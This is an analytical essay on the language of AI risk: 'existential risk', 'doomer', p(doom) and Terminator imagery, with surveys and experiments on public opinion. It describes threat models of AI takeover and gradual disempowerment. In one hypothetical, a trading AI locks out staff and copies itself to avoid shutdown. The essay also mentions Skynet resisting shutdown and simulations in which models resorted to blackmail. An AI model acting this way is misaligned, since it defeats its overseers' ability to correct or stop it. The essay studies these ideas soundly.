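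A more serious objection is that the definition contains contested moral views. Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's version to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and to a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives make the world better. The solar-system case shows what these views add, since someone who thinks a long and contented history on Earth would be a success has no reason to call it a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a minister who promised to reduce existential risk would also be promising to help humanity reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, which few ministers can have meant.

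Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative and says that the value of some futures will be contentious. The definitions leave room for other values, since readers could interpret "desirable" and "potential" differently. The drawback is that two people can agree to prevent existential catastrophe while disagreeing about which futures count as one.

Defenders of the term reply that no other word covers both extinction and a permanent loss of control, and they are right that such a term is needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from "permanent human disempowerment", in which people lose any lasting influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they may stay alive and prosperous. "Extinction" doesn't cover this outcome, and Greaves argues that a useful concept has to include outcomes that are similarly bad but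 in which humanity survives.

Still, a broad concept can be necessary without being called "existential". Greaves says in a footnote that the broader concept would ideally have a different name, but keeps the word "for continuity with existing discussions". This is an unusually explicit example of self-reinforcement, since the term is kept because it is already in use.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

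The philosopher Kasirzadeh keeps the term "existential risk" but tries to change how people picture it. On the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk from AI consists of abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

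Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a story set in 2035. Propagandists sway elections with fabricated videos that people can no longer tell from real ones. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading algorithms make markets more fragile. Each problem makes the others worse. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Society might once have coped with this, but the earlier problems have left it too weak. The initials of the problems (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilization and rights infringement) spell MISTER.

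The story does not require superintelligence. If it is plausible, then the harms that concern the AI ethics community could also cause existential catastrophe, and working on them is one way to prevent it.

By every definition in the table, however, a collapse that humanity recovers from is not existential, so a chain of surveillance, distrust and blackouts could be dreadful without qualifying. Bostrom wrote in his 2013 paper that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur, and the same applies to this argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns that showing AI could cause severe disruption is a weaker claim than showing it could end in extinction or another permanent loss.

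Other writers soon took up slow scenarios. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose influence through incremental AI development, and traces the idea to Bostrom's whimpers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, instead calls such scenarios a new class. Both descriptions are partly true, since the possibility was in the founding paper but few people had applied it in detail to AI.

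Kasirzadeh's labels have also spread, but their meaning has varied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "decisive" failure as one that comes from several systems interacting and together passing a tipping point, rather than from one AI pursuing harmful goals. That is nearly the opposite of Kasirzadeh's main example, a single superintelligence that turns the world into paper clips.

### "Extinction" and "catastrophic" as substitutes

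Everyone knows what "extinction" means, and nobody needs a theory of value to tell whether it has happened. But the word covers only the first of the four cases and leaves out permanent tyranny, unrecoverable collapse and disempowerment. An advocate who fears those outcomes must either name them separately or let the audience think that survival is enough.

"Catastrophic" covers the first three cases, including the collapse that ends in recovery. In a definition that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. This suits a regulator, who can act against a disaster that might kill ten million people without first proving that it would be permanent. But the term does not distinguish a terrible setback from the end of human history, which is the most important distinction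 for anyone who agrees with Parfit.

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows no general switch from "existential" to "catastrophic" or "extinction". *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "existential risk" in close to its ordinary sense, since it examines an argument that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh replies that the paper omits some of the ways such a threat could come about, and uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to identify them. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses "existential" in its subtitle for a slow loss of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic" as its general term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "existential" for the whole category and "extinction" for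 one part of it. These few academic papers show that all three words remain in use, but not how common each one is.

### If Bostrom had chosen another word

If Bostrom had kept the label "global terminal risk" and changed nothing else, the difference would have been almost entirely one of wording. The definition would have covered the same cases, and Parfit's comparison and the arithmetic about future lives would have worked just as well. The worry about AI would have survived too, since it had other sources. Good had published the basic argument in 1965, and Kasirzadeh credits Yudkowsky with starting the discussion of superintelligence that Bostrom later made systematic. Fewer people would have confused the concept with existentialism, though the word "terminal" might have made more people think of cancer.

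Under the heading of "catastrophic" risk, the *Dimensional Characterization* paper describes how AI might take over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. It bases this partly on the literature about gradual disempowerment, which describes the risk as existential. In this one case, changing the adjective did not prevent the paper from discussing the same mechanism.

A narrower *concept* might have made more difference. If the field had organised itself around extinction alone, writers worried about permanent tyranny would have needed a separate term, and perhaps separate institutions. Kasirzadeh's argument would also have been harder to make, because it is much easier to imagine surveillance and distrust contributing to a lasting loss of human potential than killing everyone. Although the broad definition causes trouble, it gave people concerned with present harms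 a way to argue that their concerns belong in the discussion of existential risk.

In newspapers and parliaments the effect would probably have been smaller, because most people there already took "existential" to mean extinction. The evidence for lock-in is real but modest. In 2015 Ord advised using "extinction risk" where possible, then in 2020 he put "existential risk" in the subtitle of a book. The book also covers permanent collapse and dystopia, so this isn't quite a failed attempt to switch. Greaves's footnote is better evidence, but it shows only that one specialist thought a new name wasn't worth the loss of continuity. The 2023 statement used "extinction" instead.

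## "Doom", "doomer" and p(doom)

"Doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and many of the people it describes dislike it. Nobody has the control over it that Bostrom had over "existential risk", which he could define because he was naming his own idea. The related term p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, depends more on cooperation because someone has to agree to give a number. "Doomer" is a good case for testing whether opponents and reporters can keep a word in use after the people it names have given it up.

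### From oil to AI

Early "doomers" were people who expected society to collapse after "peak oil", the point at which world oil production starts to decline. The word was in use on internet forums about peak oil by March 2008. Some people applied it to themselves, including Paul Chefurka, who used his website to encourage readers to modify their homes and consider not having children. An American army ranger advised fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude.

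In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the "doomer" as a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. The word reached a wider public in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann later complained that "doomist framing" led to the same inaction as denying climate change.

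By the time people applied the word "doomer" to AI, it already suggested giving up. That meaning fits most AI doomers badly, because they usually want governments or companies to act, which would be pointless if doom were certain. But a reader who knows the word from arguments about oil or climate may still take an "AI doomer" to be a fatalist. If so, the people who used the word in those earlier arguments influenced how it is understood in the AI debate more than Bostrom and Yudkowsky did.

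Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, took up "doomer" as an insult, along with "decel", short for "decelerationist". The New Yorker also used "doomer" in the print headline of *O.K., Doomer* (March 2024), a story about the AI safety scene around San Francisco. The headline is a pun on "OK boomer", a put-down that younger people use against older people. The online version was headlined "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" instead.

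### Who first wrote "p(doom)"?

The earliest documented use of p(doom) is in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky helped to start. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, was discussing predictions of the end of the world in general. Tyler wondered why p(doom) had "been so consistently overestimated" and suggested that the people raising the alarm wanted attention. Tyler used the term again in 2010 when warning readers against consulting the institute Yudkowsky had founded, which Tyler called a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money.

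Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes p(doom) as an inside joke among rationalists, as people in LessWrong's circle often call themselves, but the surviving comments read more like heckling. The evidence that the AI safety community took its best-known shorthand from a critic is thin. A LessWrong member who looked for later uses found none between 2010 and late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion with Yudkowsky's institute. Since P is the standard symbol for probability and "doom" is an ordinary word, a second person could easily have invented the term independently.

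The term p(doom) spread widely only in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. By July news outlets were explaining it to general readers, and in December a New York Times headline called it a "grim new A.I. metric". At gatherings like those in the New Yorker story, people started conversations by asking "What's your p(doom)?" Interviewers soon expected the heads of AI companies to have an answer. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Lina Khan, who had chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, has given a figure of about 15 percent.

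### One set of beliefs, three numbers

Such figures are hard to compare because people can mean different things by p(doom). Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, a 20 percent chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Her p(doom) from AI that arrives by 2040 could be 5, 10 or 20 percent, depending on whether the figure assumes that the AI arrives and whether "doom" means any catastrophe or only human extinction.

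| | Catastrophe of any kind | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| If human-level AI arrives by 2040 | 20% | 20% × ½ = 10% |
| Taking into account that it may not arrive by then | 50% × 20% = 10% | 50% × 20% × ½ = 5% |

She can truthfully answer 20, 10 or 5 percent without changing her mind. "Ten percent" is true in two different senses, so two people could give that answer and seem to agree when they don't. Her answer also depends on the date by which the catastrophe would have to happen. If she is sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually and thinks a later arrival would be just as dangerous, her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe at some point goes back up to 20 percent.

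A forecaster's p(doom) depends on which outcome counts as doom. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a list of probabilities because people had misread some figures he gave on a podcast. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together. Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that people build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His largest figure, 46 percent, was for humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

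Six days later, the Independent ran a headline giving a "50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". That is close to Christiano's largest figure, 46 percent, but in more than half of the futures included in that figure, most people are still alive after the ten years.

Christiano also factored people's efforts to prevent a takeover into his numbers. He told a reader that without them, the 15 percent would be more like 50. Someone who expects governments to step in might therefore give a low p(doom) and still favour very strict rules, because the low number depends on those rules. Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for yet another reason. He puts the risk above 50 percent based on his own impression of the arguments, but lowers it to between 10 and 20 percent when he takes everything into account, including the views of people who disagree.

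A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a 2024 post by Isaac King on LessWrong, describes how a conversation can go wrong as a result. Two people both think that humans will very probably lose control of the future to AI. One counts this as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90 percent. The other thinks it is about 95 percent likely but accepts it for the sake of progress, and gives a p(doom) of 5 percent. They then argue over whether AI would kill everyone, which neither was especially worried about, and never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be acceptable.

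Some of this confusion is older than p(doom). In *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, a contributor blames Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe for conflating extinction with the loss of most of humanity's potential. That seems right, but Bostrom at least defined which outcomes counted. "Doom" is just as broad but has no such definition. It is also ambiguous in another way, because a p(doom) can sound like the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable.

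### Objections from people worried about AI

In 2023 members of LessWrong debated whether to stop saying "doomer". The critic who started the discussion mainly objected that the word turns a belief people can revise, such as "Given the evidence, I think this is likely", into an identity they defend. Outsiders had chosen the word, often as an insult, and its meaning was vague. The critic had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party.

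The critic preferred "AI pessimist" or a longer description, such as "people who assign 80+% to doom". A longer phrase is inconvenient, but that could help by encouraging people to discuss arguments instead of each other.

Others replied that "AI pessimist" was no better, because it would also cover Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very critical both of AI and of people who talk about doom. One participant offered to drop "doomer" once the people it described agreed on another name, but said that everybody would have to call them something until then. This resembles the railways' problem, because there is little point in switching to a new word until other people know what it means.

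King argued against using p(doom) in January 2024. He thought the term was both ambiguous and unpersuasive. Opponents could dismiss the number as made up, and the unfamiliar language made an unfamiliar claim sound even stranger. Campaigners had convinced the world that climate change and nuclear war were dangerous without centring their arguments on explicit probabilities. King also thought p(doom) had become a sign of group membership, which made "doomers" easier to dismiss as a group. For general audiences, he recommended ordinary sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

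Yudkowsky has also objected to the term "p(doom)", as the title of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* indicates, but lists of p(doom) figures regularly give his as over 95 percent.

The Cosmos Institute objects that nobody can check the number. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could repeat the sums. There are no such records for human extinction. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explanatory article, answers that a probability can express a person's own uncertainty, much as a sports fan who gives a team a 20 percent chance might bet against it at four to one. This is a fair defence of having such a number. But a sports fan finds out within hours who won, and over many matches we can tell which fans predict well, while forecasters of extinction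 have no comparable record.

### What the words are good for

The best argument for p(doom) is that even a rough number exposes differences between speakers that ordinary language often hides. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" might mean a risk below 1 percent to one speaker and below 20 percent to another.

People can also use p(doom) to decide what to talk about next. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of leading AI companies for their figure. If the answer is under 1 percent, the conversation should be about the basic arguments, but if it is 80 percent, the two already agree on the danger and can discuss what the employee ought to do about it. The writer thinks the number is much less useful between people who already know the subject well. Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on a show called *Doom Debates*, defends the number on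 similar grounds. Over a third of the guests either reject the question or give a figure far below 10 percent, and Shapira thinks their views on policy often follow from this.

Another reason to ask for someone's p(doom) is that it encourages candour. Some AI safety researchers are cheerful in conversation and don't volunteer that they expect a catastrophe, but they tend to reveal it when asked for a number, even if they first say they dislike the question.

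None of these benefits requires the word "doom". In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14.4 percent. The survey's wording still combines two of the outcomes in Christiano's list, but it names them and sets a time limit. It is also too long for casual conversation, which is probably why people keep saying p(doom).

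The main hope for "doomer" was that it would become less insulting. Political and religious groups have often adopted their enemies' names for them, and rationalists don't seem to mind being called "rats". There are signs of this with "doomer". *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that Shapira describes himself as an AI doomer. During the 2023 debate, one participant said that people at Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work, used the word quite often and without hostility, so even then, not all the people it named rejected it.

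### The labels return in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

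Coxon's phrase is almost the one King had recommended. It is common enough that Coxon may not have got it from King, but it was a good test of King's advice, because the plain sentence made headlines by itself. Hubinger's estimate also made headlines. It put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, which specifies both an outcome and a period. A popular online table of p(doom) figures now lists it near computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's figure of 50 percent, which applies only if someone builds superintelligence, and Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.9 percent or more, which covers a hundred years.

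Early reports described Coxon in several ways, and none of the three cited here used the word "doomer" in its headline. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story on MPR News, described Coxon only by job. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called Coxon a "whistleblower" who had given up equity to leave, which suggests inside knowledge and a personal sacrifice. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) returned to an older term, crediting the resignation with reigniting "AI's Existential Debate".

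Someone writing a guide to an entire debate needs names for groups, while a reporter covering one person can describe what that person did. A week after the resignation, the news agency AFP published such a guide, which the South African broadcaster eNCA carried. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) lists Amodei, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark as "the doomers". It contrasts them with "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle.

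The five doomers have little in common beyond being worried. Bengio has put the risk at about 20 percent and Amodei at between 10 and 25, while Tegmark and Yudkowsky are both above 90. Only Tegmark and Yudkowsky would count as doomers under the 80 percent threshold that the LessWrong critic had in mind. Their occupations also differ, since Amodei runs one of the companies whose work Yudkowsky wants to stop. The article notes that Amodei's critics call this hypocritical, and that accelerationists accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. That accusation is much easier to make about Amodei than about Yudkowsky, but sharing a label may lead readers to apply it to both.

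The AI ethics community doesn't appear in any of AFP's three groups. Gebru has argued against the focus on extinction, so she could hardly be a doomer, and calling her a booster would be absurd. AFP mentions opponents of data centers, who won dozens of local votes two months later, in passing in its entry on Huang. It has no proper place for academic sceptics either. It groups Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks warnings of extinction are overblown, with investors who want AI to go faster, though doubting a danger is different from wanting speed.

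Eleven days after AFP's guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an article for the American public broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides. Its illustration included Gebru, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton and Amodei. The two-sided label had therefore not displaced more accurate descriptions.

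But "doomers and boosters" has an advantage over "a range of voices" because the two words sound alike, fit in a headline, and make each other easier to understand. "Booster" was already a common name for AI enthusiasts by 2024, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. The pair resembles the red and maroon balls in Page's urn, where drawing one colour adds a ball of the other.

Editors could still avoid the word "doomer", though most of Euronews' Latin-alphabet editions copied the English slang. The broadcaster published its own guide in many languages on the same day as AFP's. The English version was headlined *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), and the German, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Hungarian editions borrowed both words. The French edition used "alarmistes" and "partisans" (supporters), the Portuguese used words for sceptics and enthusiasts, and the Turkish used words meaning roughly "catastrophists"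 and "supporters of speed". These were one company's choices on one day, so they are weak evidence about the wider debate in each country.

### Pinker and Alexander

That same autumn the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had a long public argument about AI. Pinker had doubted predictions of AI catastrophe since at least 2018. Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker published a much longer answer on 23 November.

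One of their main disagreements is about intelligence. Pinker argues that it is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and will eventually surpass humans. As evidence, he notes that the same models tend to be best at translation, poetry and forecasting, even without special training in each.

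Alexander has the stronger argument about progress. In 2022 AI critics pointed out that models could fail to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 Pinker doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But greater ability does not by itself show that AI would kill everyone, which is what people mean by "doom".

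Pinker (2026) took the title of his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, from a comic song about nuclear war. In the subtitle, he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". People worried about extinction had long called their own work "AI safety", but Pinker's distinction puts them under "AI doom", which sounds like a prophecy. Yet Alexander's stated probability of extinction, which Pinker quotes as between one in five and one in three, implies that humanity will most likely survive.

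Pinker and the reporters would probably have kept talking about doom whatever Alexander did, and the objections of 2023 and 2024 had no visible effect on AFP. But Alexander was not trying to stop people from using the word. In an earlier post, he explained why he was less of a doomer than some other people, treating "doomer" as a matter of degree and accepting the label in part. When he quotes Pinker's point about intelligence in his open letter, he supplies a missing subject in square brackets, "Doomer scenarios", apparently his own choice of words.

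## Terminator imagery

Alexander could partly accept the word "doomer", but people who worry about AI have generally been less accepting of the picture they say journalists use for the subject, the red-eyed metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. Many of them think it misrepresents the danger and makes it look ridiculous. Their complaint depends on the press mostly printing such pictures and on the pictures changing what readers think, but the evidence for both is weaker than they suggest.

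### The picture and the argument

AI safety researchers mostly worry about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, with no malice and perhaps no robots. A picture of the Terminator's skeleton above an article may instead lead readers to conclude that dangerous AI will have a human shape, hate people and fight them in the open.

Suppose a bank tells an AI system to make as much money as possible from trading. The staff discover that it is breaking the law and prepare to shut it down. The system would earn nothing while off, so locking the staff out or copying itself to another computer would serve the goal the bank set, even if the system did not dislike anyone. Much the same applies to other goals, because a system can usually do more towards a goal if it keeps running, has more resources and faces fewer obstacles. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

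In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the script of *The Terminator* to argue that the film is closer to the case for AI risk than the imagery taken from it is. A character in the first film explains that Skynet, the military computer network, "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the sequel, the operators panic and try to switch Skynet off, and it fights back. On this reading, Skynet acts to preserve itself rather than out of hatred. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that the enemy machines in the two films lacked the personality of a proper Hollywood villain.

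| | The stock picture | The films | The researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A metal humanoid | A computer network that sends out humanoid killers | Any sufficiently capable system, perhaps only software |
| Motive | Hatred | Self-preservation | Some other goal, which people might obstruct |
| Conflict | Open war | A nuclear attack, then a long war that people can win | Perhaps no real fight, or a slow loss of control |

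The last row shows where the films depart furthest from the argument. Skynet never does anything especially clever, and the human survivors have a fair chance. skluug says the plot requires this, since there would be no film if people were bound to lose. Bostrom's 2002 paper makes a similar point, that a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct would not be much fun to watch. Anyone who accepts the argument about superintelligence should therefore say that the real danger is *worse* than the Terminator, which is unlikely to reassure an audience that they are being sensible.

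### Researchers' objections

Yudkowsky has objected to the comparison for years. By his account, more than half the time he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought this was a bad place to start even for people who knew the films were invented, because a story follows one sequence of events in detail, while a forecast has to assign probabilities to many.

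In a 2018 interview, which skluug quotes, the podcaster Sam Harris said nobody serious held the "cartoon fear" of spontaneously malicious machines. Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article about the topic. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on another podcast in March 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who imagine robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" naturally find the idea absurd. Piper preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, which would change the framing as well as the imagery by making a company the culprit.

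Avoiding comparisons to the film can also cause mistakes. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article whose headline said an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the Terminator. It described Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano answered that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or resulted from it.

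### What newspapers print

Yudkowsky's "every article" was obviously an exaggeration, but its size can be investigated. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) coded everything that appeared in 818 images from articles about AI in six German national newspapers and magazines. The articles dated from 2019 and the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

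People were the most common subject, making up 44 percent of the objects in the first period and 45 percent in the second. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent of objects, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. In the later period, 97 percent of the robots had human form, so the cliché survived when editors used robots. But robots appeared with only about 8 percent of articles on generative AI, the technology that had caused the excitement.

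These percentages make robots look slightly rarer than they were, because one image can contain several objects. The later period's 668 images contained 67 robots, so at most 10 percent of images had one. The same maximum for 2019 is about 23 percent. Because the number of images more than quadrupled, a regular reader of these titles would have seen nearly twice as many robots in the later period as in the first, even though their share had dropped.

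The coders also recorded whether the image, caption and headline mentioned social risks from AI. The share that did rose from 26 to 39 percent. In these newspapers, coverage of risk grew while robots became less prominent, which suggests that journalists can write about the dangers of AI without featuring a robot.

Evidence from six serious German publications can't show how the world's press illustrates AI, and a humanoid robot is not necessarily menacing. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe two earlier studies with mixed results. One found people in 72 percent of the New York Times's AI images and 85 percent of China Daily's, though images of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. The other, an automated analysis of news images from 2015 to 2019, found that robots were the most common type of image and becoming more common, but it didn't name all the outlets or fully explain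 how the software sorted the images. The critics' case may have been stronger before ChatGPT than after it.

The text of older articles was not especially gloomy either. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Worry about losing control of AI, a category they illustrated with "Skynet", more than tripled as a share of AI articles between the 1980s and the last years covered. It was still rare, with only 231 mentions in total, even though a single worker's vote was enough to count as a mention.

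The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, but overall coverage of AI rose sharply only after 2009, around the time machine learning began to improve quickly. If the film had been enough to make people worry, the fear should have been widespread much earlier. The film may have supplied an image for a worry that grew for other reasons. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes newer research by Sanguinetti and Palomo on "AI anxiety" in the news, in which outlets present AI as opaque and independent of human control, a framing that doesn't require robot imagery.

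### Whether pictures change opinion

The Terminator films are widely known. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as said they had learned about it from television reports. When respondents described their feelings about AI in their own words, enough of them mentioned Terminator that the coders created a category called "Skynet or Terminator". They filed it under "futuristic" rather than "worrying", so a mention of the film did not by itself count as worry.

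To find out whether the pictures have an effect, researchers have to show them to some people and not to others. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did this with 1,936 American adults in March 2020, using a nationally representative panel. Everyone read the same short definition of AI. Each person also received one of four texts, chosen at random:

- no further text;
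- a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems;
- a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity";
- both sentences, in random order.

A separate random draw determined which pictures participants saw. About a quarter saw none. Others saw either an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, or two friendly-looking household robots. The last group saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Participants then said how strongly they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

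Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a small difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence. The pictures by themselves made no significant difference and accounted for about 0.2 percent of the variation in answers.

Pictures did matter in combination with text, though this effect was also small, explaining about 1 percent of the variation in support. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Siri and the smart speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that many people did not know what to conclude from a picture until they read a sentence with the same tone.

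The gap of 0.48 on a five-point scale is between the two most extreme of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group and this much variation between individuals, chance alone would put roughly 0.3 points between the highest and lowest averages. The two groups also differed in both text and pictures, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the Terminator. People who had just read about the end of humanity and looked at two killer robots still averaged 2.22, which is mildly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint.

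The experiment tests only the effect of new exposure to Terminator imagery, a limit that matters more for path dependence than the small effects it found. It compares people who saw a Terminator that day with people who did not, but nearly everyone in both groups had grown up in a country full of such images. In a 2016 CBS News poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. If the film changed Americans' idea of AI decades ago, it changed the comparison group's idea too, and the experiment would not detect that change.

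*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested a related suspicion, that describing AI in human terms misleads people. The experiment used no Terminators, but human terms do in prose something like what a humanoid body does in a picture. The researchers gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles, either about chatbots' underlying models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets contained phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the researchers replaced with mechanical descriptions in the other half. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet containing a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

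Human-like wording had little or no effect. On questions about losing control, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, it shifted answers by about 0.03 points on five-point scales. The data favoured no effect over a meaningful one for twelve of the thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

The Doomsday packet did change some opinions. The table gives the change in average scores from before reading to after.

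| | Four neutral packets | Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | up 0.05 to 0.13 | down 0.40 (2.25 to 1.85) |
| Testing can make AI safe | up 0.13 to 0.27 | down 0.32 (2.17 to 1.85) |
| People may lose control of AI | down 0.29 to 0.75 | down 0.14 (3.21 to 3.07) |

A fall of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's width, and the evidence for it is very strong. In the last row, reading about catastrophe seems to have made people slightly *less* worried about losing control, but Hou and colleagues treat that change as inconclusive. Scores probably fell because the questions changed. People were first asked whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept, and afterwards whether they agreed that people might become unable to turn AI off. Scores fell in every group, and least among the Doomsday readers.

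Hou and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop, in which readers pick up human-like language and pass it on. Participants described a chatbot conversation in writing before and after reading. The Doomsday readers used somewhat more human-like language afterwards, but the statistical support is weak by the paper's own thresholds. Among the other readers, there was little sign that the packet's wording made a difference.

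Together, the experiments of 2021 and 2026 suggest that what an article claims about AI affects readers more than its illustration or its verbs. The comparison is slightly biased against pictures, since several pages of argument are a much bigger dose than a logo and a robot. Both experiments also measured opinion immediately after one exposure, and such effects can fade when people encounter competing frames.

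### Easy to grasp, easy to mock

skluug thinks advocates should accept the comparison. Films about hostile AI are plausible to audiences because machines might become more powerful than people and might not share their goals, and those are also the main reasons to worry in real life. Telling people that the danger is nothing like the Terminator, and then describing machines that exterminate humanity, makes them wonder what they have misunderstood. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* likewise urges advocates to make use of the genre's popularity.

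Ord has said that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with a real comet's collision with Jupiter, helped win political support for tracking asteroids, but he was not optimistic about repeating this for other risks. AI looks like a difficult case because people who use *The Terminator* to discuss its risks have to explain that they mean a different kind of AI, while astronomers could use the asteroid films without such a correction.

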